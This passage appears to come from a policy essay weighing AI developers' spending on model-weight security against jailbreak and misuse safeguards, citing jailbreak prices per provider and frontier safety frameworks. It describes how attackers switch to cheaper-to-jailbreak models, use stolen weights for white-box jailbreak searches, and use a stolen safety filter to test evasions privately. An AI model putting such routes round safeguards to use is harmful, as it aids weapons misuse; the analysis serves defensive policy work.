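Better safeguards can also push an attacker towards theft. Suppose that theft costs $12.5 million, so its net gain is $2.5 million and the service prefers accounts. If the company then bans accounts faster and halves the value of using them to $1.5 million, theft becomes the best choice, ahead of the open-weight model at $2 million. To prevent it, the company has to raise the cost of theft above about $13 million.

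The open-weight model limits this effect. However good the safeguards become, the service can still use that model, which is worth $2 million to it, so $13 million remains enough to deter it from theft. Better safeguards are simply an improvement against most fraudsters and every amateur, who could never pay for a theft.

### Moving between providers

An attacker can often jailbreak one provider's model instead of another's. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking frontier models varied by more than a hundredfold, and they warn that a terrorist could "shop around" for another model if one refuses.

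Their July 2026 prices for chemical weapons questions illustrate the problem. An attacker who fails with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $102. If SpaceXAI matched the stronger safeguards, the attacker could turn to Gemini 3.1 Pro for $307. The price would exceed $14,200 only after Google did the same, and by then the attacker might prefer an open-weight model.

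Adding providers makes this worse. Varian shows that when effort is harder for some people than for others, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more of them join, because its reliability depends on the person who finds effort hardest. If each provider independently has a 90% chance of protecting a given domain well, the chance that all of them do is 66% with four providers and 35% with ten.

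He also argues that to correct this, a court has to set a standard of due care and make only those who fall below it pay. Simply making one party pay for the other's losses after a failure doesn't work in a weakest-link system, because the system needs everyone's effort and a party who expects full compensation has no reason to make any.

FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard resembles a due-care rule in some ways. Timm and colleagues say that developers can meet it by using defences that others have already published and deployed. It covers only jailbreaks that are well known or easy to find. It has no legal force, and a determined specialist might still break a model that meets it. But if every provider met it, an attacker with little skill would gain less by switching providers.

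If several developers have models that are good enough, one company's strong weight security may only lead a thief to target a competitor. This is a better objection to spending on weight security than the low price of jailbreaks, because stolen weights from two similar companies are much closer substitutes than stolen weights and account access. The objection is weaker when only one or two companies have a model with the ability the thief wants.

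### How an attack on one route helps with another

Weight security also matters for the public service, because stolen weights can help an attacker jailbreak it. Timm and colleagues excluded jailbreak searches that use the model's internal workings, which a thief can see but an ordinary customer of a closed model can't.

The thief also avoids the risk of bans, which could add $35,000 to the cost of a search in the earlier example. That saving alone wouldn't justify a $10 million theft. But a state that already has the weights can search without risking bans and pay only for the computing, as can anyone who downloads a leaked copy. The provider's separate filters may still block the jailbreaks found this way.

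Stealing a model's safety filters would help an attacker get around them, because the attacker could check in private which requests they would flag. Filters are also likely to be much smaller than the model they protect, so limits on outgoing data protect them less well. At ten kilobytes per second, a one-gigabyte file takes about 28 hours to copy, while the model's weights would take years. A company that guards only its main weights may therefore leave its filters open to theft.

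A stolen filter does less lasting damage than stolen weights because the provider can train and deploy a replacement. But the provider must first notice the theft, and the new filter must differ enough from the old one that tests on the stolen copy no longer predict its behaviour.

Weak safeguards can also make theft easier. Attackers who can get a strong hacking model to help them can use it against the company that built it. Most data centres run Linux, so a model that can build attacks on the Linux kernel would be useful to someone trying to reach the weights. OpenAI has reported 304 critical Linux findings, with proposed fixes, to Linux's maintainers, and every fix that reaches an AI company's servers helps protect its weights. A company that sells a model with similar abilities and poor safeguards therefore needs stronger weight security than it otherwise would.

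### How developers' policies join the two

RAND's 2024 report covers preventing the theft of model weights, not the misuse of legitimate APIs. A company can use the report's security levels to judge how well it protects its weights, but not whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. Developers' own policies, and a European code that many of them have signed, connect weight security with safeguards against misuse.

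Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) links them most closely. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, recommends that a frontier developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights." Product surfaces are the services through which customers use a model. The argument has to cover both routes, so doing well on one does not make up for failing on the other.

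The attackers in this test change with the model's abilities:

- If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons, the argument has to cover individuals and fairly small teams. Anthropic suggests precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over outside software and updates.
- If a model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind, the argument has to cover well-resourced teams. Anthropic has in mind a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and thinks security would probably need to be close to SL4.
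- If a model could fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research, the argument has to cover users backed by leading states, again with security close to SL4. It also has to cover the company's own staff, including the chief executive.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own, because if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise that if it has a significant lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

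Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI research, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold by itself. METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, had examined the company's earlier claims using non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

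Anthropic has therefore passed the threshold at which it recommends security close to SL4, while outside reviews reportedly rate its own security at SL3 at best. This does not break its policy, because SL4 is part of its recommendations for the industry. Its own plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, as well as logging all critical AI development and using AI systems to search the logs for threats.

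OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, ties both security controls and misuse safeguards to a model's abilities. A commentary on that version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, explains that a model rated "High" for biological or chemical ability needs security controls even if it stays inside the company, but needs safeguards against misuse only if the company releases it to outsiders. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* adds that a "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development.

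OpenAI has since given Astra that top rating for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, this means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The commentary had pointed out that the 2025 version of the framework didn't yet specify how OpenAI would respond to such a model. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting it.

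OpenAI also said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Loosening them makes sense if attackers can switch to the competitor's model. It makes much less sense for weight security, because a competitor's badly protected chatbot doesn't make OpenAI's unreleased models less valuable to a thief.

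For each dangerous ability, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) recommends a security level based on RAND's scale and separately describes how the company will decide whether its safeguards are good enough for release. It recommends about SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons or hacking, and about SL4 for those that could automate AI research. A model can therefore need strong safeguards but only modest weight security. This fits the costs for most weapons and hacking offenders, who would find it cheaper to abuse access to a model than to steal its weights.

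The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it commit both to safeguards and to protecting the weights against theft. They must name the attackers their security should stop, including insiders, and outsiders who don't work for a state. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI.

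The code exempts a developer from the security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The earlier example of the $1,000 open-weight model shows the reasoning behind this rule. There is no similar exemption for models that are easy to jailbreak, and there shouldn't be, because a jailbroken account doesn't give an attacker what the weights do. It is difficult to decide what "less capable" means, since an open model can be ahead of the developer's model in general ability but months behind it in hacking.

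### Where the next dollar should go

One argument for funding safeguards before weight security is that the documented offenders used hosted-model accounts or downloadable models, while nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. Safeguards also protect against amateurs, fraudsters and terrorists, who are unlikely to try to steal weights.

Safeguards also give quicker results. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after building an automated system and comparing it with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic judged its own success, but it could at least run a test. No comparable test can show within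 a few months whether a company could stop a foreign intelligence service.

The record of misuse is weaker evidence than it seems, because providers can see what account holders do but not what happens on a thief's machine. People who would put weight security first also argue that secure buildings and better chips take years, while a company can improve a filter in weeks, so a company that waits until it has a model worth stealing will start too late. They add that a provider can stop further harm from a failed filter by fixing it, but can't undo a theft.

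A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that misuse through accounts does $50 million of harm a year, and that $10 million a year of extra safeguards would halve it. Suppose also that each year brings a 2% chance of a weight theft that does $2 billion of harm, and that $10 million a year of extra security would cut this chance to 1.5% after three years of building. Over ten years, each programme costs $100 million, but the safeguards prevent $250 million of harm while the security prevents an expected $70 million.

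If a theft would do $10 billion of harm, the security prevents $350 million of that in expectation and becomes the better choice. The two options are equally good at about $7 billion of harm. Nobody knows how much harm a theft would do, or how much spending $10 million on security would reduce the chance of one, nearly precisely enough to settle the question.

The weakest-link rule also applies inside the company. A thief can choose among many ways in, so half of an expensive weight-security programme may do little against a state. The simpler measures that RAND recommended, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, should come before a large programme for either weight security or safeguards. After that, a company probably gets more from better safeguards if its best model is already public and open-weight models are close behind, and more from weight security if it is holding back a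 much stronger model.

Some spending protects against both weight theft and misuse of model access. Logs that reveal an employee copying files can also reveal one misusing an internal model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes protections at every stage from research through internal use to public release. Such protections take a lot of computing power and staff time. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

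A developer can also fund weight security without taking money from jailbreak defences. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. His company, Anthropic, has delayed initial training of its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve weight protection and its alignment standards (its checks that models behave as intended). According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, it is also moving dozens of employees from building new models to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards. Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no incident had caused it. Anthropic's shares, which had only recently begun trading, rose 8%.
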